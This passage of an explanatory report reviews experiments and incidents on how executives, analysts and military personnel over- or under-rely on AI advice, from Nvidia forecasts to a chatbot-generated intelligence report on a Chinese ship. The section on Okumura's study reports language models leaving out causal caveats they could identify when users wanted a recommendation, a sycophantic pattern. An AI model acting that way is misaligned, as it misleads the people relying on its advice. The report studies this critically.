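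*The Human Factor in AI-Based Decision-Making*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports a companion study to this experiment. In it, 140 US senior executives read that an AI system had recommended investing in a new technology, then stated how likely they were to invest and how much they would commit. Depending on their decision-making style, some would have invested up to 18% more than others on the same advice.

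The researchers grouped the executives into three types. Sceptics wanted to understand every detail and kept control, sometimes because they were overconfident in their own judgement. Interactors treated the AI's advice as one input among several. Delegators handed most of the decision to the AI. Executives who usually put off decisions were happy to delegate to the AI, while highly analytical ones were reluctant to give up control.

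Everyone in the companion study received the same recommendation, so the study has no record of what each executive would have invested without it. Executives who avoid decisions may invest different amounts from analytical ones even without AI advice, which could explain some of the 18%.

The researchers suggest that some delegators may rely on the AI as a "personal insurance policy" in case the investment goes wrong. Skitka's students may have had the same motive, since they made more errors if they felt the aid let them off-load responsibility. An executive who wants something else to blame doesn't need to believe that the AI is right, and could honestly tell Charter that they trust their own judgement more while still following the AI every time.

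### Forecasting Nvidia's share price

Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, asked about 300 managers and executives to forecast the share price of the chip maker Nvidia one month ahead, a question with a definite answer. Participants first saw a chart of the recent price, which had risen steeply, and wrote down a private forecast (Çelebi, *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, 2025). The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the share in small groups or to consult ChatGPT alone. Afterwards, everyone made a second forecast.

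The executives who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by an average of $5.11, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' second forecasts proved less accurate than their first, and the discussion groups' second forecasts proved more accurate.

All of the forecasts were for one share and one month, so the accuracy result depends on a single price and is weaker evidence of harm than it appears. The finance chiefs' forecasts of the S&P 500 also shared a target, but they were repeated every quarter for ten years.

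The comparison depends heavily on where Nvidia's price finished that month. The two groups began with similar forecasts, averaging F. Afterwards the ChatGPT users averaged F + $5.11 and the discussion groups F − $2.20. If Nvidia had finished above the midpoint, about F + $1.46, the ChatGPT users' average would have been closer to the truth. Going by the averages, the discussion groups could have improved on their first forecasts only if the price finished more than $1.10 below F, so their improvement implies that Nvidia did worse that month than the executives first expected. Anything that made them more pessimistic would therefore have improved their accuracy, whether or not the reasoning was good.

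The experiment also had no group that reconsidered its forecasts without ChatGPT or colleagues. Some people revise a forecast simply because they are asked for it twice, so we can't tell how much of the $5.11 change came from ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users also worked alone while the others worked with people, so the $7.31 difference between the two groups' changes could come from the chatbot, the company of colleagues, or both.

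The average change doesn't show how much weight the executives gave ChatGPT's advice either, because a rise of $5.11 would be a large move toward a suggestion $10 higher but a small one toward a suggestion $50 higher.

Parra-Moyano and colleagues also concluded that ChatGPT made people overconfident, because its users became more likely to give forecasts with decimals. Decimals are a weak sign of confidence, since an executive who averages her own guess of $130 with a chatbot's $141 will write $135.50 without being any surer. Asking for a range, as the surveys of finance chiefs did, would have tested confidence better.

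The researchers' main explanation for the higher forecasts is still plausible. The version of ChatGPT in the experiment had no live market data, and they think it probably encouraged people to assume that Nvidia's past rise would continue. Clifton Green, a finance professor at Emory University, described evidence of this tendency in Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026). When he and his colleagues asked language models to rank shares by expected return, the models relied heavily on past returns. Rewording the request reduced this only modestly, even though the models could explain the bias when asked about it. The executives had just looked at a steeply rising chart and may have been inclined to make the same mistake, which would have made it harder for them to notice ChatGPT's bias.

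Parra-Moyano and colleagues list other possible reasons, including the chatbot's detailed and confident style and the wish not to look naive in front of colleagues, but the experiment didn't test any of them separately. A stronger version would cover several dozen unrelated shares over different months and add a group that reconsiders its forecasts without advice. Its accuracy scores would then reflect the effect of using ChatGPT rather than the movements of Nvidia's share price.

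### A little knowledge of AI

Military researchers can establish the right answer more easily, because an aircraft either belongs to the enemy or does not. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had to identify an aircraft as their own side's or an adversary's, with help from an AI system or a human analyst.

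Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who know a little to rely on it too much because they would think they understood it without knowing its limits, and people who know a lot to be somewhere in between. This is a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with slight knowledge of a subject overrate their grasp of it. As predicted, people with the least background in AI were slightly averse to it, those with a little more showed automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those with the most.

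Many executives are probably near the risky part of such a curve, having used a chatbot for a year or two without learning how it fails. However, the study compared different people at one time and didn't follow anyone as they learned, so people with a strong background in AI may always have been more careful. The scale also combined familiarity with AI, experience of using it and two quiz questions, and only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered the quiz correctly. Most high scorers had presumably used AI or read about it a great deal without necessarily understanding it.

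Horowitz and Kahn argued that the general public was a suitable sample because fairly junior personnel, not senior White House officials, identify aircraft. That is a good reason for the choice, but it also means that the results apply most directly to the people who prepare information for a commander.

### Cadets and civilians at the same task

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. Of 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, 236 completed the experiment for a very small number of bonus marks. The researchers compared them with the 702 people in the nine-country sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

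Each person practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each one whether the answer was right. They then identified ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden. After each answer, an AI system or a human analyst usually offered a recommendation, and the person could change the answer. A description presented the adviser as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right, so it was wrong about half the time. The table shows the main results.

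| Measure | 236 cadets (2025) | 702 civilians (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier tasks with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice when the advice was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Average trust in AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

One passage in the paper gives lower rates for changed answers, 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for civilians, which don't match the paper's tables. By either set of figures, cadets changed their answers roughly three fifths as often as civilians.

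The last row of the table is a reason for caution about surveys like Charter's, because the cadets and the civilians reported almost the same trust in AI, yet the civilians followed wrong advice about twice as often. Compared with the civilians, the cadets were more enthusiastic about AI's benefits and more worried about its dangers, which an average score doesn't show. They were also less likely than the civilians to believe that AI is more accurate than people.

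Cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was said to be. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when it was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still undergoing tests, while civilians made almost no distinction (11.7% and 11.4%). Whether the adviser was AI or human made little difference to either group. The cadets' habit is sensible, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to how often the adviser was right, so leaders who rely on such descriptions need to know who wrote them.

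Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups often rejected correct advice, in 44.4% of cases for cadets and 45.1% for civilians, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. This is probably because they counted people as following advice only if they switched to it. The cadets' percentages cover 516 cases, which is about the number of easier tasks in which a cadet received any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 tasks × 4/9 ≈ 524). The count therefore seems to include cases in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer.

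The AI's advice was right in about 260 of those cases, and the cadets were counted as rejecting it in 229, or nearly nine in ten. It is much more likely that most of them already had the right answer, got matching advice from the AI and kept their answer. The 44% is therefore poor evidence that cadets distrust algorithms. The figures for wrong advice don't have this problem, because nobody can switch to wrong advice without giving up a right answer. If anything, they understate the difference between the groups, because civilians were wrong more often to begin with and so had fewer right answers to give up.

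The cadets were better at the task than the civilians, which complicates the comparison. The civilians scored 52% in practice, barely better than chance, although they had unlimited time and feedback after every answer. Some of them may not have been paying much attention. People who are guessing have no reason to keep their first answer, because changing it doesn't lower their accuracy on average. The advice in this experiment was right about half the time. If each group did as well in the main tasks as in practice, advice that contradicted a civilian's answer would have been right about 48% of the time, compared with about 23% for a cadet. Switching to the advice would therefore have lowered the cadets' accuracy but made little difference to the civilians'.

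Kahn and colleagues partly address this by adjusting for practice scores, background in AI, attitudes to AI, age and sex. After the adjustment, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 60% lower than the civilians', with a margin of error from about 20% to 80% lower. The comparison includes only 20 cases of a cadet following wrong advice. Five practice aircraft are also a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment can't have removed the whole effect of skill.

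None of the other factors, including background in AI, clearly predicted who would follow wrong advice. This doesn't contradict the earlier nine-country result, because the test was for a straight-line relationship and would miss a curve that rises and then levels off or falls.

The comparison is further complicated by timing, because the civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets three years later, after chatbots had become part of student life. Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison still holds because identifying aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. That addresses the difficulty of the task, but people's attitudes to a machine's advice could have changed a good deal over those years. The cadets also all attended one American institution, and 72% of them were men, compared with 43% of the civilians.

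The researchers think West Point's training may explain the cadets' results, though they say they can't prove it. The academy teaches all cadets about working with AI, and cadets expect to use such systems in combat. But the army also selects its cadets, and they may try harder because their careers are at stake. The experiment tested only commission errors, so it didn't measure how often cadets miss a threat that the system doesn't flag.

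The finding is still evidence that groups differ in how much they over-rely on machines. It is weaker evidence about generals, because a cadet with ten seconds and a guide to wing shapes can see that the adviser is wrong, while a commander choosing between three campaign plans usually can't.

### Does expertise protect?

Some of the protection that expertise gives is simple arithmetic. Suppose a person and an aid answer the same yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent. If the person is right with probability a and the aid with probability b, then when they disagree:

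chance that the aid is right = b(1 − a) ÷ [b(1 − a) + a(1 − b)]

An aid that is right 90% of the time will be right in 86% of its disagreements with a novice who is right 60% of the time, so the novice should give way. Against an expert who is right 85% of the time, it will be right in only 61% of disagreements, so a second look is worthwhile. Against someone who is right 95% of the time, that falls to 32%. Being right more often protects people here, which is different from being senior. The calculation also makes experts look better protected than they are if they learned the industry from the same history as the model, because the two will tend to make the same mistakes.

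Experts can also see why a particular answer is wrong. The best evidence on whether they do comes from experiments where professionals perform tasks close to their own jobs. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* reports five experiments on choosing job candidates, with 1,403 students and human resources employees in total. Participants received some right and some wrong advice. The wrong advice consistently lowered their performance because they failed to reject it, and it mattered little whether it came from AI or a person.

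Doing familiar work therefore did not by itself protect people from wrong advice. But experience rarely makes people accurate at choosing candidates, as Meehl and Dawes found, so the human resources employees may have had little expertise to draw on. A structural engineer checking a load calculation might do much better. However, the pilots who shut down an engine because of a false fire message were also doing their own work, and they knew which other signs to check.

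Professionals can also reject too much advice, as the national security forecasters in the algorithm appreciation experiments did. Experience seems to make people more willing to keep their own answer, and whether that helps depends on how good their answer is.

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) reports a field experiment at a large European savings bank, where human bankers serving real customers had the final say over investment advice from an AI system. The bankers' involvement did not lower the quality of the advice. They may have overruled the AI sensibly, or they may have hardly overruled it, since approving everything would also have left the quality unchanged. The finding rules out harmful meddling on a large scale, but it doesn't show whether the bankers would have caught a serious error.

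The customers were more likely to follow the advice when a banker had the final say than when it came from AI alone, especially for riskier investments. Similarly, a board may well be more likely to accept an AI forecast once the finance director has signed it, even if the director changed nothing.

None of these experiments gave senior executives advice that the researchers knew to be wrong about a large decision in the executives' own industry. A trial in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics experiments, comes closer by having experienced managers judge a real acquisition with different kinds of AI help. Until there are more such results, the most reasonable guess is that executives are protected from bad advice only to the extent that they have expertise in the specific question. The head of a drug company may notice at once that a model assumes too high a success rate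 for clinical trials, but be no better than a layperson at judging its estimate of the savings from a merger.

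## What changes when AI drafts the options?

In the product launch example, people supplied every input to the decision. The board asked whether to launch, the sales director put the chance of high demand at 0.3, the finance director supplied the costs, and the decision tree only combined these. An executive can now type two sentences about flat sales into a chatbot and receive a diagnosis, a list of objectives, four options, some probabilities and a page arguing for one option. The executive still makes the choice, but has no colleague to ask where a number came from or which options were considered and rejected.

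Most specialists haven't gone that far. According to the World Economic Forum's *What AI’s role in strategic foresight tells us about the future* (2025), 60 to 69% of surveyed practitioners use AI to gather and summarise information. Fewer use it to suggest ideas, and fewer still use it throughout their work.

### Framing the problem

Flat sales may come from an ageing product, a high price, a weak sales team or a shrinking market. If a chatbot treats them as a product problem, the executive will get sensible product options but nothing about price. Alexandra Dobra-Kiel of the agency group Serviceplan argues in the World Economic Forum's *How AI is rewriting the decisions that leaders need to make* (2026) that AI produces a plausible view of a problem in minutes, but examining that view takes as long as before. Looking for a rival view then starts to feel like delay, and a team can test three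 possibilities thoroughly without asking whether those were the right ones to test.

Dobra-Kiel's opinion article has no data on how often this happens. Its claim that better prompting won't solve the problem is less convincing, since anyone can ask a chatbot for five rival explanations of flat sales. But an executive who already has a plausible explanation has little reason to ask.

### Objectives, and the option nobody listed

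Researchers can test AI-generated objectives by comparing them with careful lists that decision analysts have published. In *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, Simon and Siebert took six studies from the journal *Decision Analysis* in which specialists had worked out an organisation's objectives, on subjects from evacuating large buildings to developing drugs. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, for objectives in the same six situations, once with a short request and once with detailed guidance. They scored the lists from 1 to 7 on nine properties, and at least one author from each original study reviewed the scores.

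The lists scored well on properties that a reader can judge one item at a time, with a median of 6.25 for being understandable and 5 for being measurable. They scored poorly as whole lists, with 2.75 for completeness and 2 for conciseness. Eleven of the twelve lists had exactly 20 items. Even so, both building evacuation lists left out the risk to rescuers and the effect on victims' friends and relatives. Ralph Keeney, who wrote the original evacuation study, commented that both lists were "better than most individuals could create" but that neither was fit for a quality decision analysis.

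Many of the items were means to an end. For automated driving, the model listed a short response time, which matters only because it makes the car safer. Anyone who scores both response time and safety counts safety twice. Similarly, a minister who scores the hospital closure on travelling time, ambulance delays and deaths on the way counts distance three times, which makes closing the hospital look worse than it is.

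Better instructions did more to reduce repetition than to fill gaps. The detailed guidance, which included an instruction to leave out means, raised only 15 of 54 scores, most by half a point, and lowered six. Simon and Siebert then added step-by-step advice and an expert's criticism for two of the studies. The lists shrank to six objectives each, and their scores for avoiding repetition rose from about 2 to 5. Completeness went from 3 to 4 in one study and from 5 to 4.5 in the other. Missing objectives are harder for a reader to notice than repeated ones because spotting them requires knowledge of the subject.

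GPT-4o mini is far weaker than current models, though larger models of its time had similar faults. Its lists were nearly complete on only one topic, energy policy for the US Department of Defense, where the original researchers had taken their objectives from public documents. A company's reasons for wanting a particular merger are seldom public.

Leaving an objective out distorts the comparison, but leaving an option out is worse because directors can't choose it. Checking the figures on the page won't reveal that an option like the regional launch is missing, and directors who receive four well-written options may be no better at noticing the gap than the mechanics who saw shortened fault trees.

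### Trees, probabilities and rankings

*LAMDA*, also published in *Decision Analysis*, describes a workflow in which language models turn written descriptions of a problem into an influence diagram, a compact relative of the decision tree that shows how choices, uncertainties and values affect one another. The workflow checks the model's output and has it redo the parts that fail. On a set of typical problems, this led to better decisions than language models made alone, including models prompted to reason step by step. The researchers also used the workflow on disease control experts' discussions of an imaginary pandemic, and they still recommend human review. A reviewer can compare the diagram with the discussion, but if no expert mentioned closing schools, a diagram that accurately summarizes the discussion could still lack that option.

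Bohanec, Rajkovic and Rajkovic tried ChatGPT and DeepSeek on every stage of another formal decision method. The chatbots helped a good deal with collecting and structuring the criteria, but were too inconsistent to support the whole process.

Probabilities are harder to question when they come from a chatbot. If a sales director gives a probability of 0.3, a colleague can ask which customers she had in mind. A chatbot will also give reasons for its 0.3, but they may have little to do with how it produced the number.

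A board can partly check a model's probabilities by testing whether they are consistent with one another. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (2026) derives conditions that a model's probabilities must meet if they are to be any rational person's real beliefs, and applies them to medical diagnosis. A board can do a simpler version. Suppose a chatbot puts the chance of high demand at 0.3, gives the shop trial a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, and adds that a positive result would raise the chance to 0.8. The first three numbers imply 0.63, so at least one of the four is wrong. Passing this check is weak reassurance, because consistent numbers can still be wrong about the market.

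A recommendation also implies a judgement about how bad each outcome would be. If the chatbot puts the chance of high demand at 0.3 and still recommends a launch that could gain 100 million, its advice makes sense only if the possible loss is less than 43 million. The finance director puts the loss at 50 million. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, apply this reasoning on a larger scale, using a model's probabilities and choices to estimate the trade-offs that best explain its decisions. An executive can't check a recommendation this way when the only advice is that a plan has "strong potential".

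Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, found that language models could already write and evaluate business strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, had models rank 60 business models under varying prompts and assumed roles. Individual evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but when the researchers combined many of them, the rankings resembled those of human experts. An executive who asks a model for only one evaluation misses the benefit of combining them.

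*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* describes a tournament in which the best model predicted Kickstarter fundraising better than managers did. This is stronger evidence than agreement with experts, because experts can be wrong. But the projects' founders had already supplied the options, and a model that ranks other people's ideas well may not draft good options itself.

### 976 managers and a food waste start-up

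*Beyond Black Boxes*, a paper in the journal *Strategy Science*, reports a randomised experiment on Aristotle, an AI system built specifically for strategy. Aristotle follows the "theory-based view", in which a manager sets out the chain of causes by which a venture will create value and then tests the links. For example, better predictions of demand might reduce over-ordering, which cuts waste and improves profit margins.

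The full system has ten AI assistants that together define a problem, develop theories and evaluate them. The researchers tested a smaller version, in which a coordinator sent each message either to an assistant that wrote theories or to one that explained and coached. Both this version and the ordinary chatbot they compared it with ran on GPT-4o, so any difference came from the structure around the model.

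In December 2024, the researchers recruited 1,349 people online in the United States and Britain and kept the 976 who passed attention and consistency checks. These participants had four years' management experience on average. After a three-minute video on the theory-based view, everyone wrote a strategy of at least 250 words for a profitable technology start-up that would halve restaurant food waste within five years. They estimated its chance of success and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 7. They then revised the strategy without help, with the ordinary chatbot or with Aristotle, according to a random assignment made at the start. Both AI groups saw the same chat window, labelled "Aristotle". Afterwards, everyone gave new estimates, and two experts scored every strategy from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written it or how.

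People who revised without AI raised their estimate of success by about 5 percentage points just by going over their own work. The table shows how much more, or less, each measure changed for people who had AI help:

| Group and type of help | Own estimate of success (points) | Own confidence (1–7) | Experts' quality score (1–5) | Experts' estimate of success (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 976, chatbot | +1.7 | +0.21 | +0.26 | +6.2 |
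| All 976, Aristotle | +3.3 | +0.23 | −0.03 | −0.9 |
| 184 experienced managers, chatbot | +0.8 | +0.23 | +0.20 | +6.2 |
| 184 experienced managers, Aristotle | +4.0 | +0.39 | +0.42 | +5.2 |
| 113 people with PhDs, chatbot | +4.7 | +0.12 | +0.55 | +15.9 |
| 113 people with PhDs, Aristotle | +8.4 | −0.06 | +0.16 | +5.0 |

The ordinary chatbot improved the strategies a little and Aristotle did not, but both made managers more optimistic. The researchers conclude that AI amplifies overconfidence. That conclusion fits Aristotle's results better than the chatbot's, because the experts raised their estimates for the chatbot group by more than the managers raised their own. Still, even before any help, the average manager gave the start-up a 63% chance, which is very hopeful for a venture that has to halve an industry's waste in five years.

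Managers with at least ten years of management experience wrote better strategies with Aristotle. According to the paper's summary, they did so "without confidence inflation", but their confidence rose by 0.39, more than in the sample as a whole. Some of the rise may have been justified, since the experts also rated these managers' strategies as more likely to succeed, though that estimate has a wide margin of error. The gain in quality was only just statistically significant and not clearly larger than the 0.20 that similar managers gained with the chatbot.

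Differences in how participants used the systems may explain why the results varied. Participants sent an average of only 2.1 messages, and 39% sent just one. A coaching system can do little to help someone who doesn't reply to it. Among people with PhDs, 64% of those using Aristotle sent a single message, compared with 34% of those using the chatbot, and they more often asked the system to do the whole task. Experienced managers were more likely to ask Aristotle to evaluate or improve what they had written.

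The scoring may also have worked against Aristotle. The experts judged novelty, feasibility, and environmental and financial impact, but not the clarity of the causal reasoning that the system is meant to improve. Nobody built any of the start-ups, so the quality scores reflect only the opinions of two people.

The experiment is also a limited test of drafting, because everyone wrote a strategy before the AI was available. Someone who asks a chatbot first may never form their own idea to compare with its suggestions. The trial in the AEA RCT Registry compares the same three conditions on a real acquisition.

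### Strategy against the clock

*AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* (Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim, 2026) tested whether AI help leads to better predictions. The 348 online participants, who had all held jobs with some responsibility for strategy, watched pitch videos for two Kickstarter start-ups. One sold a water filter bottle and succeeded, and the other sold a charging and storage device for power sockets and failed. Participants listed the pros and cons of each and picked the one they thought would do better. About half had three minutes per start-up, including time to watch the video. Some had a GPT-4o chatbot that was instructed to use only the video transcripts.

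| | No time limit, no AI | No time limit, AI | Time limit, no AI | Time limit, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories of pros and cons, over both start-ups | 4.1 | 9.4 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Points per category | 2.4 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Information overload (higher is worse) | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Picked the successful start-up | 62% | 66% | 54% | 65% |

People with AI considered more kinds of argument, but in less depth. They gave more attention to matters beyond the customer, such as costs, competitors and funding. When there was no time limit, these matters made up 42% of their points, compared with 17% for people without AI. People with AI also felt more rushed, felt less ownership of their lists, and remembered fewer of the points they had written themselves.

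Kanis and colleagues found no significant improvement in predictions, but the experiment was too small to rule one out. Under time pressure, the group with AI did 10.5 percentage points better, with a margin of error from about 4 points worse to 25 points better. Everyone also judged the same pair of start-ups, so anything that made people favour the water bottle could have been mistaken for skill at prediction. Limiting the chatbot to the videos prevented made-up facts but removed the outside knowledge that executives would want from it.

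The loss of ownership and memory could matter in a boardroom whatever the effect on predictions. An executive who can't remember the arguments in her own paper will struggle when a director questions one of them.

### Writing the case the user wants

A chatbot drafts the argument for an option last, and sycophancy can do the most harm at this stage. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four language models released in 2026 six sets of facts in which a correlation did not establish a cause. In one, firms that had adopted AI had 15% lower labour costs, but this might only reflect which kinds of firm adopt AI. Okumura made 480 requests, half for an academic examination of the causal relationship and half for management advice on the same facts.

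The models identified a specific problem with the causal claim in 92 to 100% of answers to the academic version, but in only 7 to 18% of answers to the management version. Only 1 of 200 answers included such a warning when the user asked for a recommendation or for help presenting the idea, compared with 34 of 40 when the user asked more openly how to judge the matter.

Okumura then asked the models to reconsider their judgement "from the perspective of causal relationships", and between 73 and 100% of the answers contained the warning. The models could evidently identify the problem but didn't mention it in their initial advice, so an executive reading a confident recommendation can't tell whether the evidence is sound or the model has left out a caveat.

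Part of the gap comes from the wording, because the academic request told the models to look for exactly what the scoring rewarded. A length limit on answers may also have led the models to omit some caveats. One of the tested models, Claude Opus 4.7, did the scoring, though Okumura independently scored 50 answers and agreed with it on 90%. The low figures for management advice are still good evidence that a caveat can be missing from the first draft, before any analyst shortens it.

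Okumura treats the result as a subtle form of sycophancy, which is plausible because most of the management requests already assumed that the company would go ahead. But a consultant asked to help present a plan might also leave out doubts about it. A stricter test would give a model the same proposal from a user who supports it and from one who opposes it, and check whether the advice changes.

If it does change, the chatbot's support is worth no more than a yes from the adviser who approved 80% of everything. That support may also be harder to recognise in a list of options, because a favourite looks strong next to three weak alternatives. None of these experiments measured how often AI-generated lists set a favourite beside weak alternatives.

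### The same advice for every firm

Companies that use the same few AI models may get similar advice. Dobra-Kiel warns that these companies will develop the same blind spots, making whole industries more vulnerable to shocks. *Mean Articulation Machines* argues, mainly on conceptual grounds, that language models reproduce what is frequent in their training data. In the *Harvard Business Review*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) coined the word "trendslop" for the strategic advice that language models gave them. They think leaders may be mistaken to expect an unbiased outside perspective from these models.

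Advice that is good for any one firm can be harmful when several firms receive similar advice, because a strategy, unlike a medical diagnosis, can become wrong when others reach it too. Suppose a new market will yield 100 million in total, split equally among the firms that enter, and entry costs each firm 30 million. A single entrant gains 70 million. If five firms ask the same chatbot and all enter, each receives 20 million and so loses 10 million.

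Shared advice also makes firms more likely to be wrong at the same time. If each of five firms has a 20% chance of a serious misjudgement, on average one will get it wrong, whether or not they share an adviser. If they judge independently, the chance that all five are wrong at once is about 1 in 3,000. If they all follow the same advice, it is 1 in 5. This difference matters far more to a bank regulator or a defence minister than to a single chief executive.

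There is little experimental evidence on whether AI makes people's options more alike. Kanis and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser, in which AI help made texts more creative and enjoyable but also more alike. In their own experiment, people with AI wrote lists that were further from the average list. This is weak evidence against uniformity, because longer lists are almost bound to be further from the average, and two people who copied the same long list would both count as unusual. Neither experiment involved competing firms, which already read the same business press and hire the same consultants. The claim that AI makes firms even more alike is still mostly opinion.

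### A steer towards control

AI may also push managers toward certain kinds of answer. The MIT Sloan Management Review's *GenAI Tools and Decision-Making* describes an experiment in which MBA students imagined managing delivery drivers for Amazon. The drivers were switching off a phone app that monitored their driving, because they found it invasive, inaccurate and stressful. One group consulted ChatGPT before proposing three solutions, and the other relied on its own reflection and experience.

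The students who consulted ChatGPT were about twice as likely to propose control-based solutions, such as punishing drivers, adding cameras or encouraging them to report one another. Those who didn't use it more often proposed listening to the drivers or reviewing their workload. ChatGPT users leaned towards control even when the chatbot had suggested more humane solutions. The researchers therefore think that using the technology, and not necessarily what it suggests, puts people in a more detached frame of mind. If that's right, a leader could read the whole conversation without noticing this influence.

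The evidence is too weak to establish this. The article doesn't report the number of students or how common control-based solutions were without ChatGPT, so "twice as likely" could mean a rise from 5 to 10% or from 40 to 80%. The comparison group was also told to draw on its own experience, which may have encouraged sympathy for the drivers. A group that consulted a colleague or a management textbook would have helped separate the effect of AI from that of seeking advice. The case was also about a monitoring app, so more monitoring was an obvious answer. Some control may have been right, since the company needed the data for its safety reports.

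### What extra breadth is worth

The main gain from AI drafting is a wider range of ideas in less time. *Leveraging Generative AI for Expanding Strategic Thinking* (Wu, 2025) compared a traditional scenario planning workshop with one that used AI, among 32 managers in three Taiwanese firms. The managers thought the AI version was much more efficient, and it produced a broader range of options. The study was small and the efficiency is only their impression, but Kanis and colleagues also found greater breadth. There is less evidence that breadth leads to better decisions, and the best of it is the modest improvement that the ordinary chatbot made to the food waste strategies.

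The missing caveats are the best documented of the three risks, though it's less clear that agreeing with the user is the reason. They are also the easiest to fix, since a single follow-up question restored most of them.

A longer list of options can also make the best-looking one seem better than it is. Suppose a team considers ten options that would each lose 5 million, and its estimates are typically off by 10 million. If the errors are independent, the best-looking option will appear to earn about 10 million on average, because it is usually the one the team overestimated most. With only two options, the better-looking one would appear to earn less than 1 million on average. A longer list helps most when the company can test the ideas cheaply, for instance by trying a new price in a few shops. Acquisitions are hard to test this way, so considering ten instead of two mainly gives the company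 more chances to overestimate one.

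## What happened when leaders trusted, or overruled, a decision aid?

Automation bias is only one possible reason a decision made with a model's help goes badly wrong. Leaders also follow a bad model because its answer suits them or they are in a hurry, and sometimes the model works as designed but uses data that are years out of date. In two of the six cases here, people disbelieved or misread their equipment. One of those cases ended terribly and the other ended well.

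### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, American commanders prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after receiving an intelligence report that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen broke the story at CNN in September, and Ynetnews published one of the fuller accounts of their findings.

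An analyst at US Special Operations Command put intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined this with public information and with intercepted communications from classified databases, and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to write up the finding in the standard format of an intelligence report, and circulated it. Shortly before the planned operation, officials looked at the report more closely, learned that a chatbot had identified the cargo, and called the operation off.

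All of this comes from sources CNN did not name. According to the Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, four sources described a move to intercept the ship, but only two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it. One source said the report "almost started a war", which is a guess about how China would have reacted. A Pentagon official told The Daily Beast (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and is committed to "rigorous verification".

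Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, describes the incident as an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That is probably right about the analyst, but CNN could not establish what the cargo was, and Keating notes that nobody has reported exactly how the analyst used the chatbot or how officials found the error. If the manifest named a material that any weapons specialist would recognise as harmless, the analyst ignored available evidence, but if the entry was ambiguous, a human expert might have made the same mistake.

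The commanders are harder to fault. A standard format saves readers from asking the same questions every time. An officer who sees the usual headings assumes that a trained person compared the sources and chose the wording with care. That was reasonable when producing such a document required doing the work, but an AI model can supply the headings and the tone without it. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there have always been bad officers who don't explain where their data came from, but that AI makes it much easier to be confident while seeing less of the source.

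The mixture of sources may also have made the finding look better supported than it was. If one chatbot interpreted both the public records and the intercepted messages, a single mistake could have made both seem to point to nuclear components, and a reader would think that two independent sources agreed.

Hiding a model's role in a report also makes the other reports less useful. Suppose reports in the standard format have been right 95% of the time, and a commander will board a ship only if she is at least 90% sure. Now a fifth of the reports come from a chatbot that is right 60% of the time. The average falls to 88% (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60). If she knows this but can't tell which reports the chatbot produced, she should stop boarding ships based on any of them. If she doesn't know, she will carry on, and two in five of the boardings based on chatbot reports will be mistakes. If analysts added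 a line to each report on how they identified the cargo, she could trust the reports that didn't come from a chatbot as before.

The same thing can happen in a company without anyone intending it. An analyst asks a chatbot for the size of a market and enters the answer in the planning template. The strategy director cites it as "internal analysis", and the board reads it in a paper signed by the finance director. Each person adds some authority to the figure, and none mentions where it came from. Hill's "qualification attrition" describes how caveats disappear as information moves up an organisation. A board that never sees the caveats can still ask how sure the analysts are, but it won't think to ask what a chatbot was told if it doesn't know one was involved.

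Officials caught the error, but what prompted them to check is the most useful fact still missing. The military's ordinary checks worked, though late, if a cargo specialist found the report odd, but not if someone happened to mention the chatbot. One of CNN's sources said the error was not an isolated case.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 teachers. The United States had not publicly accepted responsibility by late September, but Stewart and Ali report that an initial military investigation found US forces were likely responsible (*Lawmakers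 demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026).

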